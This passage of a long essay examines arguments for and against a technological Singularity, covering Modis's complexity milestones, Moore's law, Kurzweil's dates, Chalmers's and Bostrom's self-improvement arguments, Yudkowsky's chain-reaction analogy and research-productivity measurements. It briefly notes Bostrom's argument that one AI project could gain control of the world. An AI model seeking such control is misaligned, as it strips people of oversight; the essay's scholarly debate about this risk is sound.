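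The data are weakest for the recent milestones, which matter most. Of the twelve lists by other people, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and only very coarsely, so the recent dates are mostly Modis's own. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later version of the analysis, acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend and hardly affects the fitted peak. Whether the curve bends therefore depends on about half a dozen later dates. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* similarly notes that the same milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

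The two curves led to different predictions. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis reported in an update twenty years later that none had appeared. A defender of the curve could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and the transformer (the design behind today's language models), which all appeared within about three years of those dates. A forecast of "milestones" is hard to test when nobody has agreed beforehand what counts as one.

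Modis's logistic curve put the next milestone 38 years after the last. The 2002 paper counted from 2000 and gave 2038, followed by 2083 and 2152. The update gave about 2033, 38 years after his date for the Internet. Modis later decided that the milestone had come early, in the form of AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) counts AI as a milestone that marks the start of the decline and adds somewhat less complexity than the Internet. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), AI adds more than the Internet, and the peak has moved from about 1990 to somewhere between 1995 and 2023. He now expects the next milestone around 2050.

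By his latest count, the Internet came 46 years after the previous milestone, and AI came only 28 years after the Internet. Every gap on his 2002 curve was longer than 28 years, while the exponential curve gave a gap of 13. So the slowdown he announced in 2002 had not begun when he expected, and the runaway acceleration he rejected had not happened either.

Modis expects complexity to peak, by analogy with physics. Cream lying on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complex. He suggests that societies may also be most complex partway through their development. Fisher and Severini object that an S-curve makes sense for something with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the Internet, but is much harder to justify for all of history. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will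 take to level off.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

If that is the disagreement, the early part of a curve can't settle it. The table compares a quantity that doubles every two years forever with two logistic curves that have ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000 but initially grow at almost the same rate.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
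| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 28 | 16,384 | 943 | 14,078 |

The first two curves differ by only 6% after 12 years and by 20% after 16. The difference at any time almost exactly equals the share of the ceiling that the logistic quantity has reached. If measurements can be wrong by 10%, nobody can detect the ceiling until the quantity has reached about a tenth of it. By then the quantity is only about six years from the halfway point, where growth starts to add less each year.

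So a critic who believes in a ceiling has to find it somewhere other than in the data.

Physics limits the growth of computing power in the very long run. Computers are made of matter, and nothing travels faster than light, so the amount of matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. Any exponential eventually overtakes a cube, so computing power cannot keep growing exponentially unless someone discovers a way to do unlimited computing with limited matter.

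Kurzweil accepts that there are physical limits but does not expect them to matter for a century or two. These limits affect the argument only if they end growth before machines can transform research. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a ceiling a million times above today's level is 40 years away, and one a trillion times above it is 80 years away. A critic therefore has to argue that the ceiling is too low for machines to transform research, and an advocate who names a date has to argue that it is high enough for them to do so by then.

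### Moore's law

Moore's law is a good test of the idea that the burden of proof lies on whoever predicts a break in a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the number rose by a factor of about two million between 1971 and 2014, or 21 doublings in 43 years.

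If someone had predicted before each of those doublings that it would not happen, simply because all trends end, they would have been wrong roughly 21 times in a row. For forecasts a few years ahead, it was right to ask for a better reason.

Engineers did have a better reason for expecting the shrinking to end eventually. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so a part 100 nanometres wide is about 500 atoms wide and can halve in width only about nine times before it is one atom wide. For the number of transistors on a flat chip to double every two years, their width has to halve every four. Shrinking from 100 nanometres could therefore continue for at most about 36 years, even if no other problem stopped it sooner. Kurzweil himself predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, because transistor parts would by then be only a few atoms wide. In 2010 Moore predicted that it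 would last another 10 to 20 years.

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which trend people mean, because Moore observed that transistors were getting cheaper as well as more numerous on each chip. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer and Intel board member interviewed for *Machines of Loving Grace*, says that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations of chips. The number of transistors in the most advanced packages still doubles roughly every two years, because manufacturers now stack them. But a stack that doubled in height every two years would be about a thousand times taller after twenty years, so this can't go on for long.

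Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he was partly right, since chipmakers now stack some circuits in layers. But the carbon nanotubes he expected to replace silicon have not done so. Much of the growth in computing for AI has come from chips first designed for graphics, which do many simple calculations at once, and from buying far more of them. Buying more chips increases total computing power but not computing power per dollar, which is what Kurzweil's chart measures.

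A critic could therefore foresee that transistors would stop shrinking, but not how much computing power people would have afterwards. Kurzweil's argument is about total computing power, and it assumes that a new technology will always take over when the old one reaches its limit. By his count, engineers had made at least four such transitions before 2001, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. After four successes in four trials, Laplace's rule gives a fifth a chance of 5/6, which is high but not high enough to treat the pattern as a law.

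*Machines of Loving Grace* gives an example of a series that stopped. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse. Trains then overtook horses, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets followed. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on the way back from the Moon, and the record still stood when the chapter was written. This series also had four takeovers, so the same rule would have given a fifth the same 5/6 probability. Kurzweil says that his law applies to all technology, so travel speed counts against it. He could limit the law to information technology, where his evidence is best, but he would then have to explain why computing should do better than transport. An advocate who relies on the next takeover should be able to name the technology that will take over and show that it works.

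### From faster chips to 2045

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by when computing will reach a threshold, and in 2001 his threshold was the computing power of the human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049. He now says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

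The first of these dates has passed. *Machines of Loving Grace* puts an ordinary personal computer at about 10^12 operations a second, which is 20,000 times too slow. Graphics chips close much of that gap, but not all of it. The threshold is also very uncertain. A 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote allowed that the brain's computing power might be ten million times Kurzweil's upper estimate of 10^19. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 46 years to grow by that factor.

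The fastest supercomputers already do about 10^18 calculations a second, fifty times Kurzweil's 2001 figure for a brain, and no Singularity has followed. Kurzweil, however, wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that engineers would get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argue that Kurzweil's timetable needs a huge acceleration in brain science, and that science doesn't progress like that. Insights arrive irregularly, and new theories sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves also describe a "complexity brake" that faster computers do not remove: the more deeply people understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

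Kurzweil answers such doubts with the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that reading the genome would take thousands of years at the existing speed. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because the technology kept improving. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that tools won't improve. But reading the genome meant repeating one well-defined task billions of times, while Allen and Greaves are talking about understanding, which is much harder to speed up by repetition. Brain scanning also hasn't improved as sequencing did. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling every year. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best such scans of living human brains in 2024 were not appreciably sharper than in 2000.

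Allen and Greaves seem to have been right about the brain, but their further claim that nobody could write the software for a Singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition now looks much less certain. Engineers built language models without first working out how people think, and these models have reached top scores on many tests that were meant to be hard for them. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore no longer enough to show that AI progress will be slow. Anyone who relies on the complexity brake has to show that it also applies to AI research, where researchers can increasingly use the systems they are trying to improve.

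## Arguments from machines that improve themselves

If AI researchers can use the systems they are trying to improve, AI could speed up its own progress, whatever happens to chips or the world economy. Good made the original version of this argument. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion because it could design better machines. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make.

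The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because each machine may be able to design a better one without the improvements adding up to much. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this series with two others that also start with a 10% gain, and shows the results as multiples of the starting level.

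| Gains in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 2.6 | 107 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | 1.33 | 1.55 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, as Good assumed, and in the middle row there is no limit to how capable the machines become. But only the top row resembles an explosion, so an advocate of the Singularity has to argue that the gains will stay large.

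### Felten and the chess programs

In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten used chess to show how the gains might shrink. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the time. For more than thirty years from the 1980s, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line, while computing power and the quality of the algorithms grew exponentially.

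Suppose that machine design has diminishing returns, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. On an invented scale, a machine with an intelligence of 10 might improve by 1 unit a year, a machine at 100 by 2 units, and a machine at 1,000 by 3. Becoming a hundred times more intelligent would only triple the speed of improvement. Over a time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, though he says nobody can know. He concludes that the burden of proof is on Singularity theorists to explain why the feedback would be stronger.

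He is right to reject the claim that an explosion will "unquestionably" happen, because one plausible alternative is enough to refute a claim of certainty. To show that there will be no explosion, however, he would have to show that machine design really is like chess.

The chess record is also ambiguous because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in points is exponential growth in odds. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises the same problem for the other side's claims of exponential growth in intelligence, which becomes linear if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Neither side can therefore settle the argument by its choice of scale. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much sooner a better machine would produce the next improvement.

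### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers divides Good's argument into steps that a critic can examine separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then argues that, absent defeaters:

1. People will build AI before long.
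2. AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
3. AI++ will follow soon after that.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. These ranges are much easier to defend than a date like Kurzweil's 2045. He thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

He offers two arguments for the claim that people will build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

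The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is one way to produce human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. A more accurate simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent either. But programmers can usually improve a program, and Chalmers thinks that if a learning algorithm produced AI, people would soon find a better algorithm.

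Walsh disputes this. He says that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy, and that systems often reach a level on some task and then stop improving, however much they are adjusted. He also thinks Singularity theorists confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and people still had to make those improvements.

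His point about speech was stronger in 2016 than it is now. A system that writes and tests programs can at least attempt AI research, which a speech recognizer can't do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can carry out together, so a machine doesn't have to redesign itself alone. It adds that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself show that improvements are building on one another.

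### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which is that a more intelligent system is always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The top row of the first table shows the result if each 10% gain in intelligence leads to another 10% gain.

Chalmers sees three ways the thesis might fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better at design. He therefore offers a narrower version, which has to hold only for one type of system and a limited number of steps, such as 100. A hundred gains of 10% would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000.

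His argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps systems create successors with more of that ability. Other abilities will then grow if they depend on that one. The argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing. This weaker assumption makes the argument easier to defend but limits what follows from it, because an explosion in programming ability might bring rapid progress in science without bringing wisdom or happiness.

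Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through a long series of machines.

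Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could reply that his argument works with design ability alone. Thorstad answers that it is then no longer obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, or that the machines he designed had any design ability at all.

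These are good objections, and the Turing example does very little to support the thesis. But Thorstad himself doubts that the thesis will hold through long processes of self-improvement, and Chalmers accepts that it may eventually fail. If each step brings a 10% gain, a hundredfold gain takes 49 steps. An advocate needs evidence that returns will hold up for that long, and a critic who denies that there will be an explosion needs evidence that returns will fall sooner.

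### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers attaches the clause "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational, in that people or the machines themselves might not want to build the next system. Others are situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the necessary industry. Chalmers also mentions active prevention, for example people stopping the research because they decide a singularity would be bad.

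Chalmers predicts superintelligence only "absent defeaters", so a critic does not contradict him by saying that a war or a ban may prevent it. To contradict him, the critic has to deny that people or machines will have the capacity to create superintelligence. A critic who grants the capacity but doubts that superintelligence will come has to name a defeater and give a reason to expect it.

Chalmers's conclusion is conditional. He claims that there will be superintelligence, which he calls AI++, if no defeater prevents it. As Prinz (2013) pointed out in reply, the likelihood of AI++ therefore depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers's timetable allows for centuries. If the chance of a permanent defeater is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% over a century and about 5% over three centuries. If it is 0.1% a year, the figures are about 90% and 74%. An advocate who predicts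 a Singularity without Chalmers's condition has to defend an estimate like these.

Counting every obstacle as a defeater would be unfair. Chalmers saw that his conclusion would be almost trivial if the word covered anything that would prevent a singularity. Upper limits and diminishing returns therefore don't count. They are reasons to think that the capacity to create ever more intelligent systems does not exist, so Chalmers has to argue against them himself.

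Limited resources are harder to classify. Chalmers says they could count either as defeaters or as limits on a machine's capacity, and that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. But it matters for the burden of proof. Suppose a machine knows how to build a better successor, but the job would take more electricity than the world generates. If the shortage is a defeater, the critic has to show that it is likely. If it means that the machine lacks the capacity, the advocate has to show that there will be enough electricity. The burden seems to belong to the advocate, because the need for electricity is a predictable part of the project, not an accident that interrupts it.

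### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers an equation in place of the proportionality thesis:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence will take between minutes and a few years.

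His most dramatic example is the one in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. At first, engineers working at a constant rate double a system's intelligence every 18 months. A system that is twice as intelligent then gains twice as many units a month from the same effort, so recalcitrance must fall as 1/*I*, where *I* is intelligence. Next, the system starts to contribute effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence. Bostrom's figures follow if it begins by contributing exactly as much as the engineers do. Setting *I* at 1 at that moment, and measuring time in months, gives

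dI/dt = (1 + I) × I ÷ 26.

The 1 is the engineers' effort, and the *I* in brackets is the system's. The *I* outside the brackets comes from the falling recalcitrance. The 26 is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so the engineers' work alone would double intelligence every 18 months. With the system's effort included, growth starts at 7.7% a month and accelerates, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

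The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. In the next table, the system starts with the same intelligence and growth rate in every case, and only the assumption about recalcitrance changes.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | 7.5 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | never |
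| rises in proportion to *I* | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years | never |

Felten's rule is close to the bottom row of the table. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, but its rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, recalcitrance rises almost as fast as intelligence does. So Felten and Bostrom can agree that machines will work on improving themselves and still make forecasts that differ by two thousand years.

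### The evidence for low recalcitrance

Bostrom says his assumption roughly matches the history of Moore's law and software. Thorstad replies that research effort was not constant, since chipmakers needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep the doublings going. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

But recalcitrance has been rising only if one measures the effort needed for each doubling. Bostrom defined it as the effort needed for one more unit, and the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold over the same period, so each unit of research effort added more than 100,000 times as many transistors by the end. If transistors measured intelligence, the eighteen-fold increase in research effort would mean that recalcitrance fell as about the 0.8th power of intelligence. With that change, Bostrom's system reaches infinity after about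 23 months instead of 18.

Thorstad's doubt that transistors measure intelligence at all is a much better answer. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligent" means and why a machine with more of it would be proportionately better at designing machines. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, each unit of intelligence did take eighteen times as much research by the end, and Bostrom's historical evidence counts against him.

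Bostrom gives five other reasons why recalcitrance might be low, and Thorstad thinks none of them supports a sustained explosion. Engineers might quickly improve the first simulated brain, give a machine a whole library to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad considers all of these plausible but sees no reason why they would take a machine to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might complete the software, or that a machine might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

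A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, asked why a human-level machine that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was still becoming intelligent. Language models have since been trained in just that way. Another participant suggested that less intelligent machines might be unable to use such resources, so the ability would appear suddenly, but pointed out that an advocate would then have to explain the sudden jump.

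### Speed, limits and the human level

Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion simply because computers are fast, but it doesn't affect Hutter's calculation, in which the programs can already do research. A capable researcher who thinks ten times as fast does ten times as much thinking in a year, even if some experiments take as long as before.

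Walsh also sees no reason why rapid self-improvement should begin at the human level in particular, since Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they had thought. Advocates reply that humans are special because only they can design intelligent machines. Walsh says this assumes what they need to prove, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the process. He is right that this isn't guaranteed. However, Chalmers doesn't treat the human level as essential. He says a system well below it could start the process if it were good enough at designing other systems.

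Walsh's remaining arguments are about the limits of computation. Some problems are undecidable, so no program can solve every case, however fast the computer. Others become harder so quickly that exponential improvement in computers can't keep up. But as he acknowledges, many of these results are about the worst case, and AI systems often get by with approximate methods. Human researchers face the same limits and still make progress. A machine could fail to solve many problems and still be far better than people at AI research.

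Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016, though he thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. His arguments are strong enough to support the claim in his title, that the Singularity *may* never be near. He also calls a Singularity improbable, which is harder to defend because he sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit of possible intelligence. He does, however, see little reason to think that limit is far above us.

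### Yudkowsky and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky treats Good's claim as an open question about how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He compares this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced an average of *k* new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. A chain reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k* if a few of the neutrons had not been released late.

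For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1/(1 − *k*). That is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If *k* stays above 1, the total has no limit.

A critic therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion just by pointing to steady past progress. When Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of their nuclear reactor in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time, until a final pull of twelve inches made the reaction self-sustaining. Fermi could predict this because he understood uranium, but Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking machines nearly as well. The reactor shows that such a threshold is possible, but an advocate still has to show that AI has one within reach.

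Yudkowsky describes three views of the returns:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", the return is only the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work give back about 6.908 units, investing those as well raises the return to only about 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and produced roughly exponential growth. AI gradually speeds this up, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part.
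- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1, and one system improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers.

He bases his argument for an explosion partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to need exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he argues that its growth should be much faster than ours.

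The evolutionary evidence is better than the Turing example because it covers a series of improvements. But the series is very short, and Yudkowsky calls his own summary "incredibly oversimplified". When someone in the reading group on Bostrom's book made a similar argument, another participant replied that selection for intelligence might have changed over time. If it became stronger, the steps could have become harder without taking longer. On enlarging brains, Yudkowsky has found a real difference between people and machines, so a critic can't assume that AI will grow only as fast as the human economy has. But an advocate of an explosion needs the returns to be large, and we can't infer their size from this difference.

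### Whether a weaker hypothesis is enough

*Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson wrote with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. It considers a weak version of the hypothesis much easier to defend than a strong one, which requires the sustained growth that Thorstad disputes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes self-improvement seriously as a possible cause of faster-than-exponential growth, but it agrees with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

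The arithmetic of the nuclear pile shows how much easier it can be to defend a weaker claim. Suppose that *k* for AI research is 0.9. Every chain of improvements then dies out, so there is no runaway, but each improvement that people make still leads to ten in total, counting itself. If the others follow quickly, AI progresses ten times as fast as it would have without them. Someone who predicts only this speedup doesn't have to show that *k* will exceed 1, let alone stay above 1 for dozens of generations.

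Proponents still have to show that AI systems would add a lot to research. A commenter under *Rebooting the singularity* objected to its default assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. The commenter argued that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good, and that running two copies is not like hiring two people with different ideas and training. One of the paper's authors replied by imagining an AI engineer called Ava, whose copies could work on different tasks and, like human engineers, retrain and come up with new ideas. A company that hired people instead, the author argued, would have to accept less and less talented ones as it grew. The commenter agreed that a couple of copies might increase output in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

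The author's reply gives good reason to think that copies would be useful, but not that a million copies would do a million times as much research. This limitation matters less for the weak hypothesis than for the strong one. If each doubling of the number of copies increased research by only 50%, a thousand copies would still do nearly sixty times as much as one.

Some consequences of a Singularity depend only on how fast technology advances, and require neither infinite growth nor a machine far above human intelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions would have to deal with enormous challenges much faster than they were designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a parliament that took three years to pass a law would face thirty years' worth of change before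 the law passed.

Other consequences depend on how powerful the machines become. Bostrom argues that a single project could advance so quickly that it gained control of the world. Thorstad welcomes arguments for catastrophic risk that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but says they face three extra difficulties. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have more time to catch up and people have more time to react. If the machines are less powerful, proponents must show how they could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. And if the danger is further away, it may be better to leave the work of preventing it to later generations, who will know more.

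The weak version of the Singularity makes a modest claim about how far AI will go, but it could still come soon. If it does, the last difficulty disappears and the other two remain. Someone who expects research to run ten times faster for a few years has a good case for preparing governments and companies for rapid change, but needs a separate argument to show that machines will take control.

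## Measurements of research productivity

People usually make the easy discoveries first. If that holds for AI research too, self-improving machines might make less progress even as they do more work. Economists have measured falling returns to research in several industries, which is the best evidence critics of the Singularity hypothesis have that the growth of knowledge will slow.

### Harder and harder ideas

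Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The fish in the shallows are easily fooled, so the first catches take minutes. Later ones take hours or days because only the deep and wary fish are left. In the same way, research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, falls as a field uses up its easier ideas.

By his figures, American regulators in the 1950s approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. In farming, developed countries raised their research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%, so a dollar of research bought only about half as much growth in 1991 as in 1971.

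The best-known measurements come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who published them in 2020. They compared the growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, with the amount of research behind it, which they estimated by dividing spending by researchers' wages. The eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites against Bostrom is their figure. Because the number of transistors kept doubling at the same pace, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by half about every ten years.

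Bloom and his colleagues also studied the whole American economy, measuring research output by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate from the same data that total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%.

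These results weaken any argument that extends a smooth curve of progress without considering what kept it smooth. An advocate who expects chips to keep improving at the old rate has to explain who will do the extra research this requires.

An advocate might answer that AI researchers will overcome the decline in research productivity. Thorstad grants that machines could avoid one cause of the decline, which is that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. But he says the main cause is that the remaining ideas are hard to find, whoever is looking for them. He seems right, and many advocates agree. Davidson and Roodman both include falling research productivity in their models of growth.

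### Which research produced the progress

The measurements are less reliable than they look, because it is hard to match a type of progress with the research that caused it. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not add up all the research that had contributed to it, including work on better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The same difficulty affects their figures for the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues tested whether those figures show that research has any effect on productivity growth, and found no statistically significant effect. Both series rise so steadily that the effect of more research is almost impossible to separate from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. There may be good reasons to think that research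 drives productivity, but these data add little support.

This weakens the critics' evidence without helping the advocates much. If the number of researchers has no measurable effect on progress, nobody can use the same data to argue that a million AI researchers would speed it up.

### Bottlenecks and small gains

Thorstad also expects a slowdown because one slow step can hold up a whole process, a point he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that engineers can't speed up, it can become at most ten times as fast, even if every other step takes no time. Self-improvement also depends on mining, building factories and generating electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

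This is a strong argument against a sudden thousandfold speedup. It is much less effective against the weak version of the singularity hypothesis, because a tenfold speedup in research would be enough for that.

Thorstad's second reason is that performance improves more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence improves in the same way, its exponential growth would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially. Thorstad invites advocates to name another measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and says nobody has supplied a plausible one.

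Advocates of a Singularity can avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by counting researchers instead. If engineers make an AI researcher twice as efficient, the same computers can run two of them, even if neither is cleverer than before. The argument for acceleration then doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. But its conclusion is that there would be an enormous number of competent researchers, and an advocate who argues for machines far more intelligent than people has to explain how these researchers would produce them.

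### How progress can accelerate while productivity falls

The equation by Charles Jones that linked technology to population has a more general form:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β).

*A* is again the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a computer of a given size can do. *R* is the amount of research per year, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in the earlier version, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

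growth rate = c · R^λ · A^(−β).

If the amount of research stays the same and β is above 0, growth slows as technology improves. This is Thorstad's pond. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that their number is proportional to *A* because more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. Replacing *R* with *kA*, where *k* is another constant, gives

growth rate = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

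The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or *r*. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With steady growth, *r* is also the number of times that technology doubles when research effort doubles. The equation has the same form as the growth law for population and output, with λ − β in place of *B*.

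If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, *r* is 1.25 and each doubling of *A* takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. These times add up to about 7.7 times the first, so the formula makes *A* infinite in a finite time. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, *r* is 0.8 and technology still improves without limit, but each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

Research productivity falls in both cases. In the first, after ten doublings, a unit of research produces only 1/256 as much growth as it did at the start. But there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so technology grows four times as fast. A critic therefore has to show that research productivity falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in the number of researchers.

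The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, also takes *r* to be 1.25, but uses 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. The table compares this case with the two above and with an *r* of exactly 1. Times are multiples of the first doubling time.

| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | All doublings |
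|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 7.9 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no end |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 | no end |

If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold improvement would take about six years in the top row and 25 in the bottom one. An advocate who gives a timetable therefore has to defend λ and β separately, which is harder than defending their ratio.

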